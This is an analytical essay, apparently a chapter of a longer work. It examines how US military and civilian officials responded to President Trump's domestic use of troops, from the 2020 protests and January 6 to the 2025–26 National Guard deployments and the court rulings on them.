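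Barr offered up to 5,000 law enforcement officers for Washington, and Esper offered as many National Guard troops. Esper still felt that Trump was close to ordering active-duty forces in, so he also proposed moving part of the 82nd Airborne Division to bases outside the city in case the Guard arrived too late. When an investigator suggested that he did this to placate the president and buy time, Esper called the description "generally accurate." He forbade the troops to go any farther without his permission, and they never entered the city.

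Esper's concession worked, but it was risky. It put paratroopers within a short drive of the White House. Only the need for Esper's permission kept them there, and Trump could fire him at any moment.

Esper made a more serious allegation in his memoir, which The Intercept (2022) reports: at that meeting, Trump asked about the protesters, "Can't you just shoot them?" According to Axios' *Esper says Trump wanted to shoot protesters*, the journalist Michael Bender had already written that Trump repeatedly called for law enforcement to shoot protesters. Bender's account supports Esper's, but both come from books rather than testimony.

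After the meeting, Trump told the country's governors by phone that he had put Milley "in charge," although Milley had just explained to him that the chairman commands nobody. On the same call, Esper urged the governors to mobilize their own Guard troops, hoping to give Trump less reason to send soldiers into their states. He told them to "dominate the battlespace," a military phrase he later regretted using.

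That evening police forcibly cleared protesters from Lafayette Square, beside the White House. Trump then walked across it to a church and held up a Bible for photographers. Esper and Milley, who was in field uniform, walked with him. Esper told investigators that he had come to the White House to brief the president on security, but learned that there was no briefing and that Trump wanted him to see the damage at the church. He said that both he and Milley thought it inappropriate for them to be there.

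On June 3 Esper opposed the president in public. In Rev's *Secretary of Defense Mark Esper Press Conference Transcript* (2020), he calls active-duty troops a last resort for "the most urgent and dire of situations" and adds, "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act." Trump summoned him and yelled that Esper had taken away his authority to invoke the act. Esper knew that a press conference could not do that but, he told investigators, was "not inclined to disabuse him of that notion." He believed the statement had ended Trump's interest in using active-duty troops, although Trump kept pressing that summer to send the Guard to Portland and Seattle.

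Esper was a civilian appointee, so his statement was not military dissent. He opposed a policy openly and left the president free to overrule or fire him. Letting Trump believe he had lost a legal power is harder to defend, for the same reason that hiding the troop numbers in Syria from him was wrong.

### Milley's apology and the letter he did not send

Milley apologized for the walk a few days later in a commencement speech to war college graduates, without clearing it with the White House. When Trump complained, Milley reportedly answered, "I'm not apologizing for you. I was apologizing for me," according to a book by two Washington Post reporters quoted in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022).

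Milley had also drafted a letter of resignation, dated June 8, which the journalists Peter Baker and Susan Glasser published in *The Divider* (2022). In it, he accused Trump of politicizing the armed forces and doing great harm to the country, and wrote that he could no longer faithfully carry out the president's orders. He never sent the letter. Baker and Glasser report that he decided to stay and fight Trump from inside.

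Milley's decision to stay kept an experienced officer in place during the election, and it avoided the crisis that Feaver and Kohn expect when a top commander resigns in protest. But defenders of civilian control fear this kind of decision. A general who believes he cannot faithfully execute a president's orders, and who stays in order to resist him, has gone beyond giving advice. Still, the testimony about the following months contains no clear case of Milley obstructing a lawful order.

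### New leaders at the Pentagon

Trump lost the election of November 3. On November 9 his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told Esper that the president was dismissing him for insufficient loyalty. Esper replied that his oath was to the Constitution. He suspected that Trump had several reasons for dismissing him, most notably their dispute over the Insurrection Act. Christopher Miller, a counterterrorism official, became acting secretary. Within a day the White House had put political allies in other senior Pentagon jobs, including Kash Patel as Miller's chief of staff.

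On November 9 Esper recommended keeping 2,500 to 4,500 American soldiers in Afghanistan. Two days later Milley received a signed order to withdraw all of them by January 15. He later called the order "odd" and "nonstandard," according to Air Force Times' *Trump ordered rapid withdrawal from Afghanistan after election loss* (2022). He told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that, after further discussion of the risks, a new order on November 17 replaced the first and reduced the force to 2,500. By Milley's account, officials persuaded Trump to change his mind, which is how civilian control is supposed to work.

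### The proposal to rerun the election

In December, Michael Flynn, a retired general and Trump's first national security adviser, said on television that Trump could send "military capabilities" to swing states and "rerun an election in each of those states," the Washington Examiner reported. On December 18, Flynn took part in a heated meeting at the White House. Trump considered proposals by Flynn, the lawyer Sidney Powell and others to have troops seize ballot boxes, according to the House January 6 Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*.

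The same day, Ryan McCarthy, the civilian secretary of the Army, and General James McConville, its chief of staff, issued a statement that the military had no role "in determining the outcome of an American election." Milley had said much the same in November. McCarthy feared that silence would scare people, and he expected Trump to fire him. Instead, he testified, someone implied that he should not issue another such statement.

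McCarthy and McConville were responding to a proposal made on television before it could become an order. They told every soldier what the Army's leaders thought and warned the White House that any such order would likely meet resistance. Officers who announce in advance which political missions they reject gain some influence over an elected president. That influence is easy to justify here because no president has lawful authority to use soldiers to rerun an election.

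Some officials also considered punishing Flynn under military law. Milley told the House committee that recalling Flynn to duty for a court-martial would be "a giant step," according to Army Times' *5 takeaways from what defense leaders told the Jan. 6 committee* (2023). *Milley Advised Against Court-Martialing Flynn and Retired Generals Critical of Trump* (2023) reports that he gave the same advice about retired generals who had criticized Trump. His advice was at least consistent, and it left retired officers on both sides free to speak.

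On January 3, 2021, all ten living former defense secretaries, including Esper, published a letter in the Washington Post. They wrote that involving the military in election disputes "would cross into dangerous territory," and that officials who did so could face criminal penalties. That warning matters to an officer trying to guess whether the courts will survive a self-coup. McCarthy, who had worked for five of the ten, took the letter as advice to be very careful about January 6, the day Congress was to certify Joe Biden's victory. He testified, "So we wanted to know where every soldier was by street corner."

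### The Guard's late arrival on January 6

Washington's mayor had asked for Guard troops to direct traffic and manage crowds at Metro stations while the city's police dealt with protesters. McCarthy was reluctant. After a Guard helicopter flew low over a crowd during the June protests, he had concluded that senior officials should approve a detailed plan before troops did anything new. Miller later told Congress that he had feared Trump might invoke the Insurrection Act "to politicize the military in an antidemocratic manner."

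They approved about 340 troops under strict conditions. No soldier could go east of Ninth Street, toward the Capitol. The Guard needed Miller's personal permission to issue helmets, body armor or batons, and could use its 40-member reaction force only as a last resort. McConville connected these limits with the December statement. Army leaders had said publicly that the Army had no role in the election, so they did not want soldiers near where Congress would certify the result.

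Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol shortly after 2 p.m. Lawfare explains that earlier orders had delegated the president's authority over the DC Guard to the secretary of defense and then to the secretary of the Army, Ryan McCarthy. The Guard's commander, Major General William Walker, therefore had to wait for McCarthy's approval to deploy troops.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10 p.m. | The Capitol's police chief gets his board's approval to request the Guard |
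| About 2:30 | Police and city officials plead for troops on a call with Army generals |
| 3:04 | Miller approves the deployment |
| 4:35 | McCarthy says he sent Walker the order to go; Walker says he never received it |
| 5:09 | McConville finds Walker still waiting and tells him to go |
| 5:20 to 5:55 | The troops arrive, by differing accounts |

Walker put his total wait at three hours and 19 minutes. Colonel Craig Hunter, his commander on the streets, had worked out a plan with the police by about 3 p.m. and estimated that the Guard could have arrived up to an hour and a half earlier. By the time the troops arrived, the fighting had mostly stopped, and a police commander had them guard people under arrest.

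Accounts differ on why the National Guard took so long to reach the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021) found that defense officials neither delayed nor obstructed the response. William Walker, who commanded the D.C. National Guard, had told the Senate that the Pentagon held back help that could have arrived in minutes (*Pentagon Didn't Delay Aid to the Besieged Capitol on Jan. 6*, 2021). *The Harder Right* (Matthews, 2021), a memo by the colonel who was Walker's lawyer that day, calls the inspector general's review inaccurate and misleading.

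House Republicans go further than Walker, claiming "considerable evidence" of an intentional delay, either in deploying the Guard or in passing on the order (Committee on House Administration, *DoD Inspector General Concealed January 6 Evidence*, 2024). They blame the delay on concern about "optics." Several people on the 2:30 call remember an Army general, Walter Piatt, worrying about how soldiers at the Capitol would look. Piatt denies using the word "optics" but agrees he said that sending the Guard was not his "best military judgment." The argument continued into March 2026, when the Office of Rep. Loudermilk (2026) wrote to the inspector general about the review.

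An essay in Just Security offers a more favorable explanation, that Pentagon leaders held troops back in case Trump gave them an illegal order. Its author thinks the result may have been best for the country even though it left Congress in danger for longer. Miller's words give the explanation some support. In interview excerpts that the Committee on House Administration released, he says there was "absolutely no way" he would have put military forces at the Capitol.

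The House January 6 committee found no evidence that anyone delayed the deployment on purpose, and blamed caution, new approval rules and poor communication. This explanation fits the timeline best. Fear of misuse explains the limits officials set beforehand, but Miller approved the deployment at 3:04, less than an hour after the break-in. Over the next two hours, McCarthy reassured members of Congress that help was coming, traveled to police headquarters, and drew up a plan that never reached the troops. Officials later disagreed about who had given the 4:35 order. McCarthy said a brigadier general gave it for him, but the general said he had heard McCarthy give it.

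Fear of a self-coup still contributed to the delay in protecting Congress, because it was one reason for the extra approvals that made it harder for a president to misuse the Guard. In December 2021 the next defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, removed one step by taking over approval of the city's urgent requests.

Guard officers made the confusion worse by quietly disobeying. Hunter's troops had loaded riot gear, including the forbidden batons, into their vehicles, and one captain said they did it "on the down low." The reaction force had also trained for riots without telling the Army's leaders. Both steps were sensible preparation, but McCarthy didn't know about them and assumed that the troops weren't ready for a riot. He later conceded that knowing about the training could have sped up his approval.

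Walker considered open disobedience. His aide remembers him asking, "Should we just deploy now and resign tomorrow?" Matthews advised him to wait. Walker said he would have deployed if not for written restrictions from his superiors. Miller, who had signed one of those restrictions, later said Walker should have deployed anyway.

Miller's answer is unfair to an officer who was following his written instructions. Walker could have protected Congress sooner only by breaking the rule that keeps generals from sending troops to the Capitol on their own judgment. Breaking it would probably have done good in this case, but a general with worse motives could also claim to be protecting Congress. A better remedy is to write rules in advance that let the local commander act in an emergency.

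### Milley's calls to China and the nuclear review

On October 30 and January 8, Milley called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described the calls as secret and wrote that Milley had promised to warn Li if Trump decided to attack. Senator Marco Rubio accused Milley of working to undermine the commander in chief and asked President Biden to fire him, according to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*.

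Milley told the Senate committee that the calls were routine and authorized. Intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He was certain that Trump did not intend to attack, and he said Esper had directed the October call to convey that. The Chinese asked for the January call, and a Pentagon official helped arrange it. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second, and Milley's staff circulated summaries. After the second call, he informed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, Meadows and Miller.

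This is a good answer to the charge that Milley acted secretly, but it doesn't settle what he promised. An American general who told a foreign commander that he would reveal a presidential decision to attack would be conducting his own foreign policy, however many people were listening. The evidence that Milley made this promise comes from a book, and the evidence against it is his own testimony to a House committee, in which he denied it and said "I'm not going to tip off any enemy," as Task & Purpose reported.

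Later on January 8, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley testified that he assured her there was no chance of an illegal or accidental launch, and told her he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. Mediaite's *'Extraordinary Moment'* reports that in his interview with the January 6 committee, Milley accepted an account of the call in which he agreed with Pelosi that Trump was "crazy." If so, his public testimony left out something important. A chairman who tells the leader of the opposing party that the president is unstable is taking part in politics.

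After the call, Milley gathered senior staff to review the launch procedures. Woodward and Costa write that he told the officers to make sure he was involved in any launch. Only the president can order a launch. Milley says in his defense that presidential directives place the chairman in a "chain of communication" so that he can advise the president before a decision. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) quotes a memo in which he denied trying to "change or influence the process" or "usurp authority."

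Reminding officers of an existing procedure is within an adviser's role. If Milley had told them to ignore a valid order until he agreed, he would have been trying to give himself a veto, but no testimony shows that he did. Still, a junior officer hearing the reminder from the country's most senior general two days after the riot may not have seen the difference. Milley said he told Miller about Pelosi's call immediately. He would have protected himself better by asking Miller, who was in the chain of command, to lead the review.

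### How much the military mattered

Pion-Berlin and colleagues call the events of January 6 an attempted self-coup, and argue that such attempts succeed or fail depending on whether the army supports them. They compare nine cases in countries that were at least minimally democratic:

| | President got his way | President failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Army supported him** | Pakistan 1958, Uruguay 1973, Peru 1992 | El Salvador 2020 |
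| **Army did not** | None | Guatemala 1993, Indonesia 2001, Ecuador 2005, The Gambia 2016, United States 2021 |

The pattern across these nine cases does not establish that the army was decisive in each one. Soldiers may abandon a president because he is already losing. In Ecuador the army withdrew its support after Congress had voted to remove the president, and in The Gambia neighboring states sent troops.

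The American case also differs from the others in that row because Trump never ordered the armed forces to help him overturn the election. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say he came closest when he told Miller to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. They also write that the Guard was delayed because officials had to wait for Trump's permission. But Miller testified that he already had all the authority he needed and never spoke to Trump that day. Vice President Mike Pence called Miller at least twice to urge him on, but had no power to give him orders.

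Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank, who study coups, argued on the day of the riot that it was election violence, not a coup. Trump's defenders say he wanted the day to be safe. In the Committee on House Administration's *DoD IG Transcripts Contradict Pentagon January 6 Report* (2024), Milley recalls that on January 3 Trump said to make sure there were enough Guard members or soldiers for "a safe event." Two days later Trump told Miller that he would need 10,000 troops, which Miller took as banter, not an order. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a White House official also remembered Meadows discussing the Guard with the mayor.

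These remarks count against the idea that Trump planned to leave the Capitol undefended, but they don't explain why, as commander in chief, he called no senior defense official during the attack. Meadows had also written on January 5 that the Guard would be there to "protect pro Trump people." The self-coup label does not depend only on the riot. Trump had pressed state officials to change their results and Pence to discard electoral votes, and if those efforts were illegal, they fit the definition of a self-coup even without a mob. Federal prosecutors charged him over them in 2023 but dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, so no jury has decided whether they were illegal.

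The civilians who turned down Trump's requests deserve more credit than the generals, because each of them faced a real demand. Judges rejected his fraud claims dozens of times, election officials in Georgia and Arizona would not change the count, and Pence refused to throw out votes. If several of them had given in, Trump would have had a legal argument to put to the army, and officers would have faced a much harder decision.

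The Joint Chiefs made their position explicit in a memo to all troops on January 12. They wrote that any act to disrupt the constitutional process "is against the law" and that Biden would be inaugurated. Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat this as further dissent from the president's wishes. But Congress had already certified the result, so the chiefs were telling soldiers to respect a decision that civilian institutions had made.

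The military may have mattered more in December. Trump had seen his defense secretary and top general oppose him in June, and on the day he discussed seizing ballot boxes, the Army's leaders publicly ruled out a military role in the election. He had reason to expect resistance, which may be why he gave no order. But White House lawyers also fought the idea when he discussed it, and he may have dropped it because of them. Neither the December statement nor the January memo shows how a colonel would have responded to a signed order, with a legal opinion attached, to collect ballot boxes.

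## US troops in US cities: the statutes, the deployments and the courts

In June 2025 President Trump sent troops to an American city over the state governor's objection. Within seven months, troops had deployed or been ordered to deploy to five more cities. In 2020 Esper and Milley had talked Trump out of using active-duty troops before he gave an order. This time soldiers received signed orders backed by legal arguments and had to decide whether to obey.

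### When a president may use troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully use federal troops to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorized it. In practice, this keeps soldiers from arresting or searching civilians, though they may guard their own bases or lend the police a helicopter. The act covers National Guard members once they are federalized, but not while they serve under a governor.

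The Insurrection Act is the main exception, and troops sent under it may enforce the law. Congress passed its sections between 1792 and 1871. Before using it, a president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. In 2025 Trump relied on a separate and much less familiar law, Section 12406 of Title 10, which applies only to the National Guard.

| Legal power | What must be happening | Can the governor block it? |
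|---|---|---|
| **Insurrection Act, section 251** | An insurrection against a state's own government | Yes, because the state has to ask for help |
| **Insurrection Act, section 252** | Obstruction or rebellion that, in the president's view, makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | No |
| **Insurrection Act, section 253, rights trigger** | Violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights, which the state cannot or will not protect | No |
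| **Insurrection Act, section 253, obstruction trigger** | Violence or conspiracy that obstructs federal law | No |
| **Section 12406** | Invasion, rebellion or the danger of either, or a president "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law | No, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 |
| **Title 32** | A federally funded mission that the governor accepts | Yes |

The Insurrection Act's obstruction trigger is its broadest. Read literally, it could cover two people who agree to block an immigration agent's car. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue from the law's drafting history that the trigger gives presidents much less power than the literal reading suggests. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, calls the law vague but "not a blank check."

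Before 2025, the only president to rely on section 12406 without the Insurrection Act was Richard Nixon, who used an earlier version in 1970 to have Guard members sort mail during a postal strike. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that section 12406 is not an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, so troops called up under it may not police civilians. The administration answered that the president also has an inherent constitutional power to protect federal staff and property, and that soldiers who do this are not executing the laws.

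The law restrains the president least in Washington, DC, where he commands the Guard directly. The Justice Department has long maintained that the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the city's Guard unless the president federalizes it.

Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for military officers or civilian officials to bring troops or other "armed men" to polling places, except to repel armed enemies. Orpett (2026) argues in *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban* that this ban applies even when a president has a broader power to deploy troops. The law's history supports her, because the original 1865 version also allowed troops who were needed "to keep the peace at the polls," and Congress later removed that exception. A president could therefore invoke the Insurrection Act to send soldiers into a city and still have no right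 to station them at its polling places.

### From Reconstruction to Los Angeles

Soldiers have protected American elections as well as threatened them. In September 1875 Mississippi's governor, Adelbert Ames, asked President Ulysses Grant for federal troops because white paramilitaries, acting as the armed wing of the state's Democratic Party, were murdering people to stop Black men from voting. *American Troops at the Polls* (Villanueva et al., 2026) points out that Grant had the authority to act and had used it twice before in similar circumstances. This time his government did not send troops, the violence continued, and the Democrats won the legislature.

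The Posse Comitatus Act followed in 1878, partly because Southern Democrats wanted to stop soldiers from supervising elections in their states and protecting Black voters there. The act now protects voters from a president's misuse of troops.

In 1957 Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used his state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, despite a court order to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act, sent about a thousand soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division, and federalized the whole Arkansas Guard, which removed it from Faubus's control. Guard members who had been turning the students away in early September were soon protecting them. They had obeyed both Faubus and Eisenhower, so it is hard to credit the outcome to the soldiers' own judgment.

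The last president to use the Insurrection Act before Trump's second term was George H. W. Bush, in Los Angeles in 1992. Riots broke out after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist, and Governor Pete Wilson asked for help. Bush federalized the California Guard and sent soldiers and Marines. The general in charge then turned down many police requests because he believed the Posse Comitatus Act still restricted his troops, although the Insurrection Act had lifted the restriction. Some officers in Hanson and Knuppe's survey made a similar mistake thirty years later. This mistake makes civilians safer if the president is abusing his power, but it can leave a city without help that its elected leaders have lawfully requested.

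### Six deployments in seven months

In early June 2025 immigration raids in Los Angeles set off protests, some of them violent. Trump federalized 2,000 members of the California Guard, who arrived on June 8, and a second memorandum on June 9 added 2,000 more, according to a later injunction order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). About 700 Marines joined them. Deployments to other cities followed:

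| City and start | Troops | Commander | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles**, June 2025 | About 4,000 Guard and 700 Marines | President | Protect immigration agents and federal buildings |
| **Washington**, August 2025 | More than 2,000 Guard, from the city and from Republican-led states | President for the city's Guard; formally, home governors for the others | Reduce crime |
| **Portland**, September 2025 | 200 Oregon Guard ordered in | President | Protect an immigration building and its staff |
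| **Chicago**, October 2025 | 300 Illinois Guard and about 200 from Texas | President | Protect immigration agents and federal buildings |
| **Memphis**, October 2025 | About 150 Tennessee Guard at first | Governor | Support a crime task force |
| **New Orleans**, December 2025 | 350 Louisiana Guard | Governor | Help with crime and holiday crowds |

The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of these deployments at about $496 million by the end of 2025.

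In Los Angeles the troops mostly stood outside federal buildings and accompanied agents on immigration raids, setting up roadblocks and perimeters while the agents made arrests. Marines detained at least one civilian, an Army veteran on his way to a veterans' office. In July, Guard members with military vehicles accompanied agents through MacArthur Park, in an immigrant neighborhood, for about an hour as a show of force. In Washington, soldiers patrolled tourist sites and subway stations, and some picked up litter. A gunman shot two of them near the White House that November, killing one. A photograph published with Lonsdorf's *There's growing concern that Trump may deploy the National Guard* (2026) shows Guard members still walking the National Mall the next July.

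The administration had a serious case for acting in Los Angeles. Protesters had thrown objects at federal officers, set cars on fire and damaged buildings. Turley (2025), a law professor who defended the deployment, objected that the trial judge played down arson, looting and potentially lethal attacks on officers. The president is responsible for enforcing immigration law, and a state that dislikes the law has no right to let a crowd obstruct its enforcement. California replied that its police were handling the disorder, that troops would inflame it, and that the president had bypassed the governor.

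The case was weaker in Portland. Protesters had forced an immigration building to close for several weeks in the summer, but by late September, when Trump called the city "war ravaged," the protests were small and mostly quiet. In Washington, Memphis and New Orleans, the purpose was to control ordinary crime, which is not one of the conditions in section 12406. The administration did not need that section in those cities, because it could use the DC Guard or troops from states whose governors had agreed to help.

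### How much to trust the president

California sued on June 9. On June 12 Charles Breyer, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ruled that Trump had met none of the conditions in section 12406. Using dictionaries from around the time Congress wrote the law, Breyer concluded that a rebellion has to be violent, armed, organized and open, and aim to overthrow or resist the government as a whole. He found that some violence in a largely peaceful protest did not qualify. He ordered Trump to return the Guard to Governor Gavin Newsom. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the order the same day.

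A week later three appeals judges, two appointed by Trump and one by Biden, unanimously let the deployment continue. They rejected the government's argument that the president's decision was "unreviewable," according to the Missoula Current, but their review in the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) was deferential. They asked only whether the president had made a colorable, or plausible, assessment within a "range of honest judgment." They did not decide whether there was a rebellion. They found the attacks on officers enough for Trump to claim plausibly that he could not execute the law with "the regular forces," which they took to include civilian federal officers. They also held that a governor has no veto, even though the statute requires orders to go "through the governors." The law professor Ilya Somin, writing in Reason (2025), thought the judges got several important points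 right but reached the wrong result.

Under this test, a state can win only by showing that the president's account of events is implausible, and Oregon nearly did. On October 4, 2025, Karin Immergut, a Trump-appointed district judge, blocked Trump from federalizing Oregon's National Guard, ruling that his claims were "simply untethered to the facts." Two of three Ninth Circuit judges lifted her order in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025). They thought Immergut should have let Trump consider the more serious violence earlier in the summer. The third judge, Susan Graber, noted in her dissent that Portland's protesters were known for wearing chicken suits and inflatable frog costumes, and urged the full court to step in.

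On October 22 the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the Los Angeles decision, over a dissent by Judge Ronald Gould. Six days later it agreed to rehear the similar Portland case and set aside the panel's ruling. Law & Crime called the October 22 order a boost for the administration because it left in place the rule that courts must be "highly deferential."

### The Supreme Court and the "regular forces"

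The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Chicago, also gave the president "great deference" but ruled against deploying the troops. "Political opposition is not rebellion," the judges wrote. They added that a protest does not become a rebellion merely because the protesters are well organized, use civil disobedience or want major changes in government. The administration then asked the Supreme Court to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued.

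On December 23, 2025, the justices refused by six votes to three. Their reasoning depended on the meaning of "regular forces," a phrase the lower courts had mostly passed over. The administration took it to mean the federal officers who normally enforce immigration law, so a president could call up the Guard when the immigration agency was overstretched. The majority thought it probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president may call up the Guard under this condition only when the Army and the other services would not be enough to execute the laws.

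Because the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the Army to execute the laws, a president must identify a law that lets soldiers do so before he can show that they are inadequate for the task. The administration had not identified one for Illinois. It also claimed an inherent power to protect buildings and agents, but it had argued that such protection was not executing the laws. The claim therefore did not help it under section 12406, which applies only when the president cannot execute the laws.

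The ruling was preliminary, but it removed the legal basis for the deployments in Los Angeles and Portland as well as Chicago. On December 31 Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities, and warned that troops might return "in a much different and stronger form." The ruling did not affect the deployments in Washington, Memphis or New Orleans. In Washington, a district judge had found the deployment unlawful in November, but an appeals court let it continue. A Tennessee judge ruled against the Memphis deployment under state law, but those troops also stayed during an appeal.

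The Court's reasoning may also push presidents toward stronger measures. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, observed that the majority's reading could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. The Insurrection Act is the most obvious statute that lets soldiers execute the laws. Braver (2026) reports in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* that some commentators called the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for this reason.

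### The rebellion ruling of October 2026

The Los Angeles case continued long after the troops had gone home. Moore (2026), in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*, reports that the Justice Department tried to drop its appeal but the court refused. Dropping it would probably have spared the government an appellate ruling on what counts as a rebellion.

On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 against Trump's federalization of the California National Guard. After the Supreme Court's decision, the administration could no longer rely on its argument about the regular forces, so much of the case depended on whether there had been a rebellion or the danger of one. The court held that Trump's claim was not "a colorable assessment," according to the California governor's press release, reprinted as *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard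 Was Illegal* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the majority also found that Trump had violated the separation of powers by using authority that Congress had not given him.

The Ninth Circuit's decision was a divided ruling on a preliminary injunction, so Newsom overstated it when he called it a "complete rejection" of the deployment. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, writes that the court found the federalization "likely illegal" and that the ruling's immediate effect was small. He values the ruling for its narrow definition of rebellion and for giving presidents only limited deference.

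Braver agrees with the result but finds the same ruling less encouraging, because the judges still called their standard "highly deferential." The two accounts are compatible. Trump lost under a deferential standard because the protests in Los Angeles were so far from a rebellion. A president with a somewhat better pretext, such as a riot in which a few people carried guns, might meet it.

### What remains open under the Insurrection Act

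In January 2026, during protests against immigration agents in Minneapolis, Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act, and the Army put about 1,500 soldiers on standby. He then said he saw no immediate need to use the act. If a president invoked it, courts would have to decide how far to accept his account of the emergency.

The main precedent for accepting a president's judgment that an emergency exists is *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, refused to report when President James Madison called up the militia during the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and he argued in a later lawsuit that there had been no real emergency. The Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists and that his decision binds everyone else. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that an army could not act quickly if every soldier could first demand proof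 of the danger.

That is a good reason to stop a soldier from second-guessing a president during an invasion, but a weaker reason to stop a judge from examining a deployment when a governor sues, because the soldiers can keep obeying while the court decides. Courts could therefore review the facts behind a domestic deployment quite strictly without giving individual soldiers the right to do the same.

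In *Deference Due?*, Braver (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the statute's wording. Only section 252 applies whenever the president "considers" that the courts can no longer enforce the law. The other three triggers depend on what is actually happening. Braver argues that Congress intended this difference, so courts owe the president deference under section 252 and much less under the other three.

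His historical evidence comes from three stages in the law's drafting. When Congress wrote the first version in 1792, it rejected deferential language. In 1861 it added the forerunner of "considers," but only to the trigger about judicial proceedings, to settle a dispute over Abraham Lincoln's use of force against the seceding states. When Congress added two more triggers in 1871, it did not repeat the phrase, though it could have done so if it wanted deference everywhere.

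This reading is persuasive, but it protects less than it seems to, because the president chooses which trigger to cite. A careful president would cite section 252 and claim the deference that Braver concedes. Braver thinks courts could still check a president who relied on that section in several ways. Its wording would help them, because it requires the president to consider it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, which is hard to believe in a city where judges are holding trials and marshals are carrying out their orders. But no court had tested Braver's theory when he published it, and the recent appeals rulings on section 12406 tend to weigh against it.

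Braver evidently does not want to rely on interpretation alone, since *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference* (Braver, 2026) proposes that Congress repeal the obstruction trigger, end judicial deference and limit the protective power. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) would replace the overlapping laws with one statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review. Either change would help soldiers as well as judges, because officers can more easily recognize an unlawful order when the law specifies the conditions for a lawful one. Congress would probably have to override a president's veto to enact either.

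### Troops and the 2026 midterms

Many Democrats feared that Trump would use troops to influence the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. *Democrats Mobilize Over Fears Trump Will Deploy Troops to Polls* (Goba and Gould, 2026) reported that he had not ruled out sending soldiers or federal agents to polling places. In July, Senate Democrats rehearsed their response to several kinds of disruption, including armed federal personnel near the polls. Senator Alex Padilla of California said they were preparing to challenge any "pretext" for a deployment before it happened. Lonsdorf reported in September that the fears were growing, despite strict federal and state laws against using troops this way.

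The Pentagon said it had "no plans" to involve itself in the elections. Six days before the vote, the journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *National Guard Mobilizes for Election* (Klippenstein, 2026) that Guard units were mobilizing in all 50 states. According to unnamed military sources, their mission was mainly to support federal cybersecurity, but also included guarding critical infrastructure and observing ballot drop boxes and polling places. He also published an order in which Hegseth told military intelligence agencies to "mobilize every asset" to defend the election against foreign interference.

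Klippenstein reproduced the text of Hegseth's order, but his account of the mobilized Guard's mission relies on sources that readers cannot check. He published before the vote, so his article is evidence of what some officials planned, not of what soldiers did on election day.

Even if the report was accurate, the mission may have been mostly lawful. Guard cyber specialists have helped states protect election systems for years, and in April 2020 Guard members in civilian clothes worked at understaffed Wisconsin polling places during the pandemic. They served under their governor, at the request of local officials. Soldiers under federal command who stood at a polling place in uniform, and the officer who sent them, would be in a very different legal position.

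California's press release presented the October ruling as a safeguard for the midterms because it warned the president that courts would reject invented rebellions. The warning probably has some value, but courts may be too slow to protect an election. The Ninth Circuit took more than 16 months to decide that the Los Angeles federalization was probably illegal, but most voters cast their ballots within a few weeks or on a single day. Breyer's first order took three days, but the appeals court suspended it within hours.

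Officers may therefore matter more at a polling place than they did in Los Angeles. They could recognize an order to send troops there as illegal without judging whether a rebellion existed, and they could themselves face prison for obeying it.

### Did soldiers restrain the president?

Governors and judges did much more than soldiers to limit the 2025 deployments. Four thousand Guard members went to Los Angeles when ordered. States brought the lawsuits that removed troops from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, and none of those lawsuits depended on a soldier's refusal.

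Some soldiers did object. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops in Los Angeles, testified at a trial before Breyer in August 2025 that he had opposed an early plan for the MacArthur Park operation. Gregory Bovino, a Border Patrol chief, had responded to the objection by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. The objection changed the operation's timing and form but did not prevent it, and it went ahead three weeks later after Hegseth approved a revised plan. Sherman had followed Feaver and Kohn's recommendation to raise concerns before a decision is made and then carry it out.

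That July, The New York Times reported that a company commander and a battalion commander who objected to the Los Angeles mission had been moved to other work, and that at least 105 of the troops had sought counseling. In Illinois, two Guard members told CBS News that they would refuse to deploy against their neighbors. Both were running for office as Democrats, so their statements were also campaign messages.

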